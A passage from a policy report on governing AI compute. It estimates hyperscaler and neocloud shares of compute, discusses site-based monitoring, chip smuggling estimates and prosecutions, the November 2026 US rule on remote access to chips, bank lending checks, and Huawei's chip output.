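The hyperscalers' share may have started to fall since then. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia reported that its other customers led its growth, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the hyperscalers' share of data center sales to 53%. The ownership estimates end in December 2025, so they can't show whether the decline has begun.

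Frontier developers relied on the hyperscalers more heavily than one would expect from the 71% figure. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI accounted for about 10% of the compute used by the five leading American developers, nearly all of it in its parent company's data centers. CoreWeave also supplied some of the compute, but even if its whole working fleet had served these developers, the hyperscalers would still have supplied about 77%. Their actual share was therefore probably between 77% and 90%.

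### How many operators a regulator would have to watch

The table lists the hyperscalers first, then the other operators for which Epoch AI gives figures. It uses a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. The last row relies on an outside estimate, cited by CoreWeave, that the company is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined.

| Operators watched | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
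|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% |
| And CoreWeave | 15.1 million | 75% |
| And xAI | 15.6 million | 78% |
| And Tesla | 15.7 million | 79% |
| And the next 15 neoclouds | At most 16.6 million | At most 83% |

Five companies cover 70% of compute, but 23 would not cover 90%. Nobody has published a full breakdown of who owns the remaining compute, so the number of companies needed to reach 90% or 95% can only be a rough guess. The 15 neoclouds in the last row average at most 57,000 H100-equivalents each. If the remaining owners were that size, a regulator would have to monitor around 50 operators to reach 90% and around 65 to reach 95%. The numbers could be lower if the remaining owners include a few large Chinese companies, or higher if they include many small operators.

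A scheme without China could not cover 95% of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies officially own just over 5% of it, according to Epoch AI, and smuggled chips add between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or another 1.5 to 8%. Even if every operator elsewhere took part, the scheme would cover only about 87 to 93%.

The cloud stage is therefore a chokepoint for a regulator satisfied with monitoring 70 or 80% of compute. Beyond that, each additional operator adds very little coverage, and a developer with something to hide is more likely to use an operator that is left out.

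### Neoclouds and their customers

Neoclouds mostly rent out Nvidia chips, often from buildings they don't own. CoreWeave, the largest, had 49 data centers in spring 2026 and leased essentially all of them, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. The table shows what some leading companies have built or promised. The capacity figures are from The Energy Mag for CoreWeave and the investment site I/O Fund for Nebius. The figures for chips that Nscale and IREN have ordered or promised are from Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), and the values of the Nebius and IREN contracts are from Bajarin's *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* (2026).

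| Company | Capacity in 2026 | Major customers |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1.5 gigawatts active at midyear, about 3.7 contracted | OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic |
| Nebius | 3.5 gigawatts contracted, most of it not yet active | Meta (up to $27 billion) |
| Nscale | 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips promised, mostly not yet running | Microsoft |
| IREN | 50,000 Nvidia B300 chips on order | Microsoft ($9.7 billion) |

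Lambda and Crusoe are harder to measure. Epoch AI notes that Lambda's revenue is a small fraction of CoreWeave's and that figures for the chips Crusoe wholly owns are not easily available.

CoreWeave's share of the world's AI compute has probably held steady or risen slightly. Its active power capacity grew 76% in the first half of 2026, from 0.85 to 1.5 gigawatts. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, or about 73% every six months. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so CoreWeave's compute probably grew faster than its power capacity.

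Many of these contracts put a second company between the neocloud and whoever uses the chips. If Microsoft rents chips from Nscale and then rents them to its own customers, Nscale's records list only Microsoft as the customer, so a regulator has to ask Microsoft who is using the chips. This makes monitoring easier in one respect, because the hyperscalers' records cover more compute than the hyperscalers own. But if Nscale and Microsoft both reported the same chip-hours, a regulator who added up their reports would count those hours twice unless both reports identified the individual chips.

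The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has even more layers. Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle buys the computing equipment, and OpenAI uses it. In March 2026 the campus held about 510,000 H100-equivalents. The site's owners could report how much electricity it draws and Oracle could report chip-hours, but OpenAI knows what the chips are computing. A monitoring law would have to specify which of these companies must report. The best choice is usually the company that contracts directly with the end user, which here is Oracle. Each company further up the chain could name its own customer.

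When a neocloud rents directly to a frontier developer, as CoreWeave does to OpenAI and Anthropic, the customer is easy to identify, but the neocloud may depend on that customer for money. CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September 2026, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Its interest costs for the quarter were $846 million, about four times its operating income, and it expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the next three months.

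Yields on some of CoreWeave's bonds have passed 16% (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). Its chief executive said most of the capital the company needs in 2027 will come from customers' prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia. A company in that position would find it very hard to report or cut off a major customer.

Nvidia's conflict of interest over its tracking tool is greater with neoclouds because it owns part of some of them. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia makes these investments to keep a few hyperscalers from dominating its market. Lenders may also take over a neocloud's chips if it fails. A duty attached to the data center would more easily stay in force after a change of owner than one attached to a company.

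### Developers with their own data centers

xAI used to depend partly on other companies' chips, and it trained Grok 2 on chips owned by Oracle. Under a reporting law, Oracle could have told a regulator about that run. SpaceXAI now mainly uses the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, which held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For a run there, SpaceX would be reporting on itself.

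Colossus also shows how quickly a private cluster can become a cloud. In spring 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. It has since rented capacity to Google too. At the same time it planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A law that covered only companies selling cloud services would have missed these data centers in 2025 and covered them in 2026, although the chips at Colossus 1 could train a frontier model equally well in both years. The broader definition in *Governing Through the Cloud* avoids this problem by covering both private clusters and clouds.

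More developers are acquiring their own capacity. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUv7 chips through Broadcom, Google's design partner, and Epoch AI inferred a target of about one gigawatt for 2026. That is roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. In France, Mistral has a cluster of 13,800 chips, which Air Street Press recorded as coming online around midyear.

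Chip sales and electricity use can still show the maximum compute that an operator that reports on its own training could have used, but they cannot replace an outside cloud company's independent account of a customer's activity.

### Government-backed data centers

Companies own most sovereign compute, which made up 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Epoch AI describes these projects as championed by governments and owned by corporations, often neoclouds based outside the United States. Nvidia says most of the demand comes from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. These countries could require their operators to keep and share records, although a government may be reluctant to burden a national project it has promoted.

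**The United Arab Emirates (UAE)** has the most detailed terms of access. Until July 2026, exporters needed a license to send it advanced AI chips. BIS then published a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, that removed this requirement for approved recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
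- The Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, whose approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. The rule expects them to become American companies by then or apply again.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. The approvals name recipients but do not limit how many chips they may receive. They also remove BIS's chance to set license conditions, such as its requirement that Chinese buyers of the H200 check their own customers. BIS still has an export control officer in the UAE, rules against forbidden uses and users, and the power to change the list. If G42 became an American company, Congress could also place reporting duties on it directly. Until then, the Emirati government has the clearest authority to regulate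 G42's data centers, and its own agencies may buy the same chips.

**Saudi Arabia's Humain** has announced plans for up to 600,000 GB300 chips. They would equal about 1.5 million H100s, using Epoch AI's figure of about 2.5 H100-equivalents for the slightly older GB200. Most of this capacity has not been built. Of the roughly 2.1 million chips of this generation that Air Street Press tracked in July 2026, operators had deployed just under 5%, and about 80% were merely announced. The deployed count is too low, since Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene alone implies about 200,000 working chips by March. The UAE's exemption does not extend to Saudi Arabia, for which BIS enforces its license requirement. BIS can therefore require Humain to keep records as a condition of getting chips, while Saudi authorities have direct power over the site.

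**The European Union's planned AI gigafactories** would be public-private data centers with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Germany's JUPITER, the largest public machine in Europe by Air Street Press's count, has 23,536. Public supercomputers are among the easiest facilities to monitor, because the body that runs them publishes their size and decides who gets computing time. That body could also require users to register large training runs as a condition of access. A gigafactory that sold capacity commercially would need the same customer checks as any other cloud, under the law of the host country or the EU.

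### Which countries have anything to regulate

A government can inspect a data center on its own territory without another country's permission, but most countries have no large AI data center to inspect. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, listed every cloud region (a group of connected data centers in one area) of three American and three Chinese hyperscalers as of October 2023. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions offered the graphics chips used for AI. China and the United States had 49 of the 101.

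They sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

- **Compute North:** 17 countries, including the United States and China, had Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips, which are suited to training. Only the United States and the Netherlands had H100s.
- **Compute South:** 13 countries had only the older V100, which is better suited to running finished models.
- **Compute Desert:** every other country had no AI chips from these six companies.

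A Compute North government could require an audit before a model is trained on its territory. A Compute South government could more plausibly control which models run there. A poor country in the Compute Desert has neither option, so it would depend on supervision by foreign governments.

The study counted regions rather than chips, and it left out TPUs, neoclouds and private clusters. It is also three years old. In 2023 the UAE and Norway were both in the Compute Desert. Now the UAE's government and two of its companies can buy Nvidia's best chips without a license, and Norway is the planned site of a 100,000-chip Stargate project. But the broad pattern may well still hold. Ten experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues helped explain it: developers can send training work to a distant data center with little loss of speed, so cloud companies gain by concentrating their best chips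 in a few places.

Hosting a data center gives a country limited information about who uses it. Many customers connect remotely, so a machine's location does not determine who its users are (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). The host government can demand the operator's records, but the developer may be on another continent, beyond the reach of the host's inspectors.

### Counting sites instead of operators

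An operator's total computing power is a poor guide to whether it can host a frontier training run. CoreWeave had about one gigawatt of capacity in spring 2026, or around 860,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio of computing power to electricity. That is an average of 18,000 at each of its 49 data centers. SpaceX had less computing power at the end of 2025, but it was concentrated at two sites, each large enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

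A regulator could instead list every site above a certain size. A run as large as Grok 4's takes about 100,000 H100s for three months, so the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could have filled at most 120 to 160 sites of that size. The real number must be much lower, because some sites are several times larger and many chips are in smaller ones. Besides Abilene and the two Colossus sites, the list would have included Amazon's campus in Indiana, with about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and its site in Mississippi, with about 200,000, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

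The list would grow quickly if the regulator also covered smaller runs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months takes only about 20,000 H100s, and as many as 600 to 800 sites could have held that many. The longer list would include JUPITER, which could complete such a run in about 75 days if it did nothing else.

Sites are a better basis than companies for deciding what to monitor. A large data center is hard to hide, and its owner cannot shrink it by dividing it among subsidiaries. A list of sites also covers neoclouds, developers and governments on the same terms. Norway has taken a step in this direction by requiring data center operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues note.

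It is still better to make operators answer questions, because they hold the contracts and usage records. A sensible rule would cover every site above a threshold and require the company that assigns the chips there to users to report on all its sites, including the small ones. Otherwise CoreWeave could host a large run across several data centers that were each below the threshold.

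## Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad

A list of large data centers helps a regulator only if the chips are where their owners say they are and the regulator can learn who uses them. Smuggling defeats the first condition. An exporter lawfully ships a chip to one country, and someone then moves it to another, usually China, without a license. Offshore rental defeats the second condition because a Chinese company that could not have bought the chip uses it over a network, while the chip stays in a country where its owner may lawfully keep it, such as Malaysia.

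A location check could expose a smuggled chip, but a rented chip would pass because it has not moved. The company that rents it out may be the only one that knows who the customer is. American export controls dealt almost entirely with the movement of chips until November 2026, when BIS issued its rule on remote access.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. If the true figure is at the top of the range, most of China's AI compute is smuggled.

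Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both the export side and the Chinese side. On the export side, it collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025 about chips that had gone missing or gone to China, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Its central guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that 25% of smuggling becomes public, with a range of 10 to 80%. Dividing 282,000 by 0.25 would give 1.1 million, but Epoch AI's median from this side is 530,000 because it discounted allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China.

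On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from alleged diversions | Through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
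| Epoch AI, from resale in China | Through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, both combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale estimate used several of CNAS's assumptions. Epoch AI also notes that it combined the two sides by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the final range. The true uncertainty is probably closer to the wider ranges in the table's first two rows.

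Almost 90% of the export-side estimate of 282,000 comes from allegations about two cases, servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. If either turned out to be badly overstated, the estimate would be much lower.

Researchers who count only what they can document find far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million in Chinese universities' purchasing records from July 2025 to January 2026. In trade records from 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. These figures are good evidence that smuggling continues but don't reliably measure its scale. C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly.

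The total also overstates what any one Chinese developer could do with smuggled chips. In principle, 660,000 H100-equivalents could carry out six training runs the size of Grok 4's at once, but many of the chips went to different buyers in small lots. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, which is enough to run or fine-tune a model but far too few to train a frontier model.

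### What prosecutors have alleged

The largest criminal case suggests that some buyers obtained much more than that. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants had a Southeast Asian company buy about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

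Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion in servers was equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. If the $510 million in servers had the same mix of chips, it was equivalent to roughly 29,000. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 29,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days. A few weeks of this trade could therefore have supplied a cluster large enough for such a run, if all the servers went to one customer.

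Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reported that one of the defendants, a co-founder of Supermicro, left its board after the indictment. All three defendants are presumed innocent. Each is charged with conspiring to violate export control law, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, and with two lesser conspiracy charges that carry maximums of five years each. When prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026, two of the defendants had been arrested and one was a fugitive.

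Prosecutors also allege that the defendants tried to deceive both the manufacturer's auditors and Commerce Department inspectors. If they did, a warehouse visit is weaker evidence than the sampling calculations for inspections suggest, and a remote location check would be a valuable second test.

Other cases are much smaller. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors accuse three people of seeking chips worth millions of dollars. An earlier announcement, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, concerned four people in the United States. Few allegations have been proved. One case in Epoch AI's database, involving 1,776 chips, has produced a plea deal. Those chips account for less than 1% of the compute in all the allegations.

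The Megaspeed case involves both suspected smuggling and rented computing power. C4ADS cites press reports that the company was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Reporters found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed also rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies, which American export rules generally allowed at the time.

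### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to exports, and BIS had long held that letting a foreigner use a computer is not an export. It took this view of cloud computing in a January 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An export meant shipping hardware abroad or letting someone abroad obtain software or code, and a cloud customer who sends in work and receives results obtains none of these.

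This mattered little for AI until the United States restricted advanced chip sales to China in October 2022. By 2026 the license requirement for those chips depended on where a company was headquartered, so a Chinese firm needed a license to get Nvidia's best chips even for its own data center in Malaysia. It could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian or Singaporean owner. In April 2026, Epoch AI described such rentals as generally permitted, as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not use the chips for a forbidden purpose.

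The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The government never enforced it, and the November rule formally repeals it. The November rule also makes statements about the legal status of past rentals to Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls those statements contestable. Operators that believed they were following the law in 2025 therefore can't be entirely sure that BIS agrees.

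### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The rule does not declare remote access to be an export. It regulates the chips, and makes their legal status depend on whom the data center serves. The Bureau of Industry and Security and Morrison Foerster describe the main steps:

1. An exporter needs a license to send covered chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows that the data center will supply "significant" compute to certain customers. The same applies to anyone who re-exports the chips or transfers them within a foreign country.
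2. The customers in question are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. That group includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.
3. Compute is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed.
4. Linked data centers count as one. Sites are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole.
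5. A data center that takes on such customers later, using chips it already has, needs a license at that point.
6. A data center that already served such customers must get a license within 90 days of November 19, 2026, which means by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
7. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows its users, are exempt.

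BIS reviews license applications case by case, so a license requirement is not a ban. Chip exporters and data centers must also investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership.

A separate part of the rule deals with smuggling. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license, regardless of who will use them, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that they will be diverted to other countries. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if BIS receives reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

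The exemption for recommender systems is sensible in principle but hard to check. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could use the same chips to rank videos or to train a language model. Detecting training with a workload classifier would not be enough, because recommender systems need training too. Someone would have to determine what kind of model the chips were training, and the operator usually can't see that.

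### What 12 million units amounts to

BIS introduced total processing performance (TPP) in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units

In 16-bit arithmetic the chip is half as fast, but each operation has twice as many bits, so the answer is the same. The threshold is therefore equivalent to:

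12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

It takes only about 300 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to reach it. If 760 H100s worked for a full year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, they would perform:

760 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same chips more than ten years, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than fifty. A Chinese company that stayed below the rule's threshold at a single data center could not train a frontier model there in a useful amount of time. Training one model across several such sites would require a fast connection between them, which could make them linked data centers under the rule. But unrelated jobs at unrelated sites would not be counted together. Morrison Foerster expects the method of aggregation to be a main subject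 of public comments.

BIS could have set the threshold much higher if it wanted only to prevent frontier training. At the same utilization, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months takes about 42 times as many chips as the threshold. The threshold also covers a great deal of inference. A copy of a model with a trillion parameters needs 13 H100s, so 760 H100s could hold 58 copies, enough for a modest commercial service. BIS says it means to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) argues in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold covers almost any AI data center.

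TPP measures the size of the cluster a customer can use, not how long the customer uses it. Renting 800 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, even though renting 700 for three years does not. The rule is easy to apply because an operator can check a contract against it before any work starts, without counting chip-hours or estimating utilization. Ignoring duration also means BIS will receive applications about many customers who could never train a powerful model.

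### Who has to enforce it

BIS must now decide case by case which foreign data centers may keep their Chinese customers, and every operator that already has such customers faces the same February deadline. BIS also has to review the new applications for five countries, read the reports on American companies' shipments and look for operators that never apply. Malaysia alone has 117 data centers, its investment minister said in early November, although some have no AI chips or no Chinese customers.

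The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the BIS announcement, but BIS has to interpret it and will get questions such as when two sites are "linked". Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never before seen a BIS rule drafted outside the agency.

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly enforcement can move. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected its sites with the Singapore authorities. The United States did not put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist until November 24, 2026, about 17 months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has criticized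 the Commerce Department for acting late. President Trump suggested that the department had held back to avoid a quarrel with China. If so, a shortage of inspectors may not have caused the delay, and more staff would not prevent others like it.

Host governments can act faster when they want to. In *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, Mustaffa (2026) reports that after the blacklisting, Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data center operators not to host or serve the seven entities. Malaysia can inspect its own data centers without asking anyone, so this helps BIS more than several additional officials in Washington would. But Malaysia also has a reason to limit its help, because data centers and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and China was among its largest foreign investors.

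The rule's sanction works best on companies that are still growing. An operator that ignores the February deadline risks losing access to new American chips, which would ruin a neocloud with customers waiting. Losing access would matter much less to an operator that has all the chips it wants and does not expect to replace them for years.

### Banks as a second line of checks

The rule had its first visible effects on lending, because neoclouds borrow heavily to buy chips. Within a week of the rule taking effect, four loans worth $7.8 billion for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent faced delays or extra reviews, though none had been cancelled, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reported that Citi and JPMorgan had by then added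 terms on American chip exports to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, a former supplier to Megaspeed.

AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a republished Reuters report, describes two other projects in which lenders want to know whether the borrower needs a license:

- Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September and has not yet drawn on it. Its lenders are asking whether its chips can legally enter Indonesia and serve customers remotely, and what would happen if the United States delayed or withdrew a license.
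- PaleBlueDot, a California neocloud, is seeking about $600 million for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Whether it needs a license may depend on whether the chips will run recommender systems.

Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that banks may refuse to release money for chips until a borrower shows its license. Data center operators may also require customers to say who will use the capacity and to report changes in ownership or use. Private companies are adopting these KYC checks to protect their own money. A bank with $3 billion at stake has a stronger reason to investigate a neocloud's customers than the neocloud does, because the neocloud depends on them for income.

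But banks can enforce only what the license requires. A lender will want proof that BIS has approved the Chinese customer, but it has no reason to ask what the customer's model can do. Lenders also have little influence over hyperscalers that buy chips with their own cash, or over data centers that finished buying their chips before the rule.

The wider damage to the industry is hard to judge so soon. Asia-Pacific borrowers raised $36.9 billion for data centers from January to December 2, 2026, 45% more than in 2025, but nearly all of that came before the rule. The bank Natixis counts $48 billion in syndicated loans to Southeast Asian data centers since 2023, including $3.6 billion for projects with Chinese owners and tenants. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never be built. Alibaba was more cautious, saying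 that the rule could affect its expansion abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

### Remote access bills

Congress may go further than BIS. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, and the House has passed it. Senators have proposed other measures, including one that would let Congress review licenses for selling advanced AI chips to China.

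Lawler's approach could close a gap that the November rule seems to leave. The rule applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in Virginia. A law would also last longer than the rule, because BIS can amend its interim rule after the comment period and a later administration could return to the 2009 position.

A regulator would learn little from either the rule or the bill about developers outside the embargoed countries. A French or Emirati company could rent 100,000 chips in Malaysia without triggering the remote access requirement. Still, the rule shows that the United States can impose customer checks on foreign cloud companies it cannot license directly, as long as they need American chips.

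That dependence may weaken if Chinese customers look elsewhere. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth in smuggling from 2024 to 2025 to changes in export controls. Companies that lose access to rented chips in Malaysia will have a similar incentive to find other sources. Some may buy approved Nvidia chips under the looser licensing policy of January 2026, and others may turn to processors from Chinese designers, whose sales no American agency records.

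## Chips made in China and agreements between governments

A government can use a chokepoint only if it has authority over the companies there. The US government can order Nvidia to report its sales, and it can impose requirements on TSMC, which depends on American equipment and customers. It has no such power over China's leading AI chip designer (Huawei), its leading fab company (SMIC), or its largest memory maker (CXMT). Their chips can go from the factory to a data center without leaving any record that an American or European regulator could demand.

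### How much compute China has

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little more than a million H100-equivalents. Each of the top American hyperscalers owned more than that, and China's share had been falling. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A later estimate is about twice as high. Epoch AI's research page *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. This estimate uses customs records, so it counts chips by where they went instead of who officially bought them. If smuggled chips were added to the lower figure, using the central estimate of about 3% of the world total, the gap would shrink by more than half.

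Figures released in China are close to the lower estimate. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a count of 788 quintillion 16-bit operations a second in June 2025 and a forecast of 1,037 quintillion by the end of that year. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per H100, the forecast equals about 1.04 million H100s. The match may be partly luck, since the Chinese count may cover different machines. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese systems as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

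### What Huawei can make

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips. Because Nvidia's chips are also much faster, Huawei's output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power (880,000 H100-equivalents compared with 23 million).

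Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's software is also less mature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. So a given number of H100-equivalents probably does less work in practice if the chips are Ascends.

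Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines. With older ones, it fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects that ratio to last through 2030. SMIC can still make processors in large numbers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put its advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that if SMIC used all its capacity for Ascend chips, it would make tens of millions of processor dies a year, with two needed for each Ascend 950.

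The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's production for the year depends on four sources of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | A slower type, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
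| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and stacks smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had no other source of this memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory makers, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but 60 to 90% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

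A regulator should care more about how much Huawei produces than about how that compares with Nvidia's output, because the size of a dangerous training run does not depend on how many chips Nvidia sells. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output could equip eight clusters, each able to repeat Grok 4's training run in three months.

### Whether export controls protect the chokepoint or split it

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls keep most AI compute in a supply chain that the United States and its allies can monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that concentrating compute this way means fewer governments would need to take part in a monitoring scheme.

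The supporters' best evidence is that Huawei can make few AI chips without foreign parts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is as fast as an H100, so those exports would nearly quadruple the AI compute Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025.

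The same article claims that even if Huawei's production grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's figures don't support this for Huawei's total output of 880,000 H100-equivalents. A hundred times that is 88 million, almost four times what Nvidia will make in 2026. The claim is roughly right only for chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, where Epoch AI estimates a nearly 200-fold gap.

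Critics reply that the controls are creating the rival they were meant to prevent. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* calls them a "catalyst" and reports that Chinese open-weight models are increasingly both trained and run on domestic chips. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, citing the Financial Times, expects Huawei's AI chip revenue to grow by at least 60% in 2026, to about $12 billion, based on orders. Huawei overtook Nvidia in China after Washington tightened controls on the H20 and official Nvidia exports paused. According to Epoch AI, this lead could build on itself, because developers who must use Ascend chips expose software faults that Huawei can then fix.

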